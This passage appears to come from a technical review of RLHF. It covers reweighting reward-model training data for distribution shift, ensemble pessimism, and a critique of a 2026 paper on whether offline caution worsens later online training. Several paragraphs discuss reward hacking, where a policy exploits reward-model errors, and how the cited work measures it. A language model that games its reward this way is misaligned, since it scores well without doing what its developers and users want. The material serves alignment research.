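The noise grows quickly as π moves away from μ. The effective sample size is roughly the number of comparisons divided by the average squared weight, which for independent pairs is C(π)⁴, where C(π) is the coverage coefficient. For a policy that matches the best of 16 samples from μ, the average squared weight is about 68, so 10,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of about 150. If the log-ratio between the two policies is normally distributed and their KL divergence is 10, the average squared weight is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The error bound from Ackermann and colleagues also grows as the policies separate, because it is proportional to the largest possible weight. Doubling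 that weight requires about four times as much data for the same guarantee.

Weighting cannot help with a response that μ never produces, because it has no votes to multiply. The method therefore requires that μ can produce every response the policy can. Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models formally satisfy this condition, but weighting is just as useless for responses too rare to appear in a real dataset. Common sampling settings that exclude unlikely tokens also make some responses' probabilities exactly zero.

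### How much the weights contribute

Retraining the reward model after every policy update would cost too much, so Ackermann and colleagues retrain it after every 100,000 training samples and call the number of stages m. They also restart the KL penalty from the latest policy at each stage, on the grounds that the new reward model is accurate there. With a Skywork reward model as the judge, the policies' win rates against the datasets' reference responses were:

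| Task and model | DPO | PPO | Reweighted, m = 2 | Reweighted, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Short chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

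The 6.9B model used GRPO, a relative of PPO. The first row averages three runs, and the others come from one run each. The three-stage method's gains over PPO are large on summaries and smaller on chat. It also had a higher win rate than PPO (70.4% against 57.0%) when GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final judgements.

The weights probably explain little of this. To control the noise, Ackermann and colleagues raise each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 2 × 10¹⁷ into 1.04. A second adjustment brings it even closer to 1. The reweighted loss is therefore almost the same as the ordinary one, unless the log of a pair's weight reaches the hundreds.

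Their ablation on summaries supports the same conclusion. In single runs, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Restarting the KL penalty with a new reference, without changing the reward model, raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the two-stage gain therefore came from the new KL reference. Raising the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03, which makes the weights much less uniform, gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4% with no clear trend. The ablation also lacks a reward model retrained with equal weights, so it can't separate the effect of weighting from that of fitting a new model.

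Restarting the penalty caused trouble for REBEL, and it weakens the penalty here too. Ackermann and colleagues tried PPO with other values of β. The best value improved PPO, but PPO still fell short of their method at the same KL divergence. Letting the policy move in stages may work better than letting it move the whole way at once.

The clearest evidence for weighting comes from an artificial task with two-dimensional actions and unflattened weights. The first reward model was accurate only near the starting policy, and the true reward during PPO rose and then fell. With reweighting, the policy came close to the optimum in three stages. The reward model was a network with four hidden units, far too small to fit the whole reward, and the starting distribution covered the whole area reasonably well. A reward model for text may also be misspecified, but its data cover a far smaller part of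 the possible responses.

The method needs the probability of every response under the model that wrote it, which rules out most public datasets. If the team selected pairs after sampling, for example the best and worst of several, the simple product in the denominator is also wrong. Weighted preference optimisation, an earlier variant of DPO, needs only the current policy's probabilities, which it uses as weights. Ackermann and colleagues show that this adjustment is correct only if μ was uniform. They say it consistently improved on DPO, but in their results it did worse in three of six settings.

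### Pessimism with neural reward models

Neural reward models lack the closed-form lower bound that linear rewards have, so developers need another way to apply pessimism. Xiong and colleagues prove that pessimistic RLHF is sample-efficient on offline data and derive versions for both PPO and DPO. A pessimistic variant of reward distillation, the family of methods that includes REBEL, appeared in 2025.

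In a common approximation, the developer trains an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons, each with a different random start or resampling of the data, and lowers a response's score when the models disagree about it. Ackermann and colleagues cite three papers in which training with ensembles gave better policies. According to the title of one, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a reward.

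An ensemble can detect only errors on which its members differ. In the summariser example, if five networks all continue the trend towards longer summaries, they will all give a 200-word summary a very high score, and subtracting their disagreement will hardly lower it. A true lower bound would cover every reward function that fits the votes, including those that fall after 40 words.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that caution in offline training can make later online training worse. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of β, where a higher value means more caution. They then trained each policy online on GSM8K mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward, and measured how often its answers were correct. Their measure of damage adds up the amount by which the learned reward exceeds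 accuracy, with each taken relative to its starting value. The total was 31.1 for β = 0.310, 43.0 for β = 1.000 and 145.8 for β = 2.379.

This is weak evidence. Three values fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so the perfect rank correlation that Sahoo and colleagues report can't be significant at the 5% level they claim. They report no repeated runs, although their appendix recommends at least three. They also increased the KL penalty in online training along with β, so the runs differed in more than the offline setting.

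A run's first batch can also distort the damage measure. For the lowest β, the gap between relative reward and relative accuracy fell as low as −3 million, probably because the formula divides accuracy by its starting value plus about 10⁻⁷, a term added to avoid dividing by zero. If the first batch had no correct answers and a later one had 36%, relative accuracy would be about 3 million. The measure counts only positive gaps, so such a run would look almost free of reward hacking as soon as it got any answer right. The lowest damage score may therefore reflect an unlucky first batch.

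Their explanation also conflicts with their results. They propose that a high β makes the policy's output less varied, so that it produces responses the reward models score inaccurately. But the token-level entropy, a measure of variety, was nearly the same for all three policies, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the derivation in their appendix shows entropy rising with β. The high-β policy's responses were also closer to the reward models' training data. However, the three reward models' scores differed more on these responses, which is worth investigating with more runs.

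Even if this result were reliable, it would not be evidence against pessimism as the theory defines it. A high β in DPO keeps the policy near a reference model, whether or not that model resembles the preference data. The online stage used the average of the three scores and never subtracted their disagreement. At most, the experiment could show that staying close to the reference model offline may not protect a policy that later trains on a flawed reward, especially when the online penalty is reset to measure distance from the new policy.

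### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | New labels | Probabilities under μ | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing pairs | Yes, but fewer for the same accuracy | Not needed | Which responses raters compare |
| Collecting again | Yes, in every round | Not needed | Where the responses come from |
| Reweighting | No | Needed for every response | The weights in the reward model's loss |
| Pessimism | No | Not needed | The score that the policy maximises |

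The four remedies would have different effects in the summariser example. If the candidate pool includes 200-word summaries, raters will compare them from the start under an optimal design. Collecting again would reveal the problem once the policy started writing summaries longer than readers like. Reweighting wouldn't help, because every vote in the dataset favours the longer summary. Pessimism could keep the policy's summaries close to 40 words, but it wouldn't show whether readers prefer 60.

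A team with a small labelling budget can combine pessimism with active selection, since both can use the same estimate of uncertainty. A pessimistic policy avoids the responses whose scores are most uncertain, so it will seldom write the ones the team most wants to label. The team has to generate some of its candidates from another source, such as the reference model at a higher temperature.
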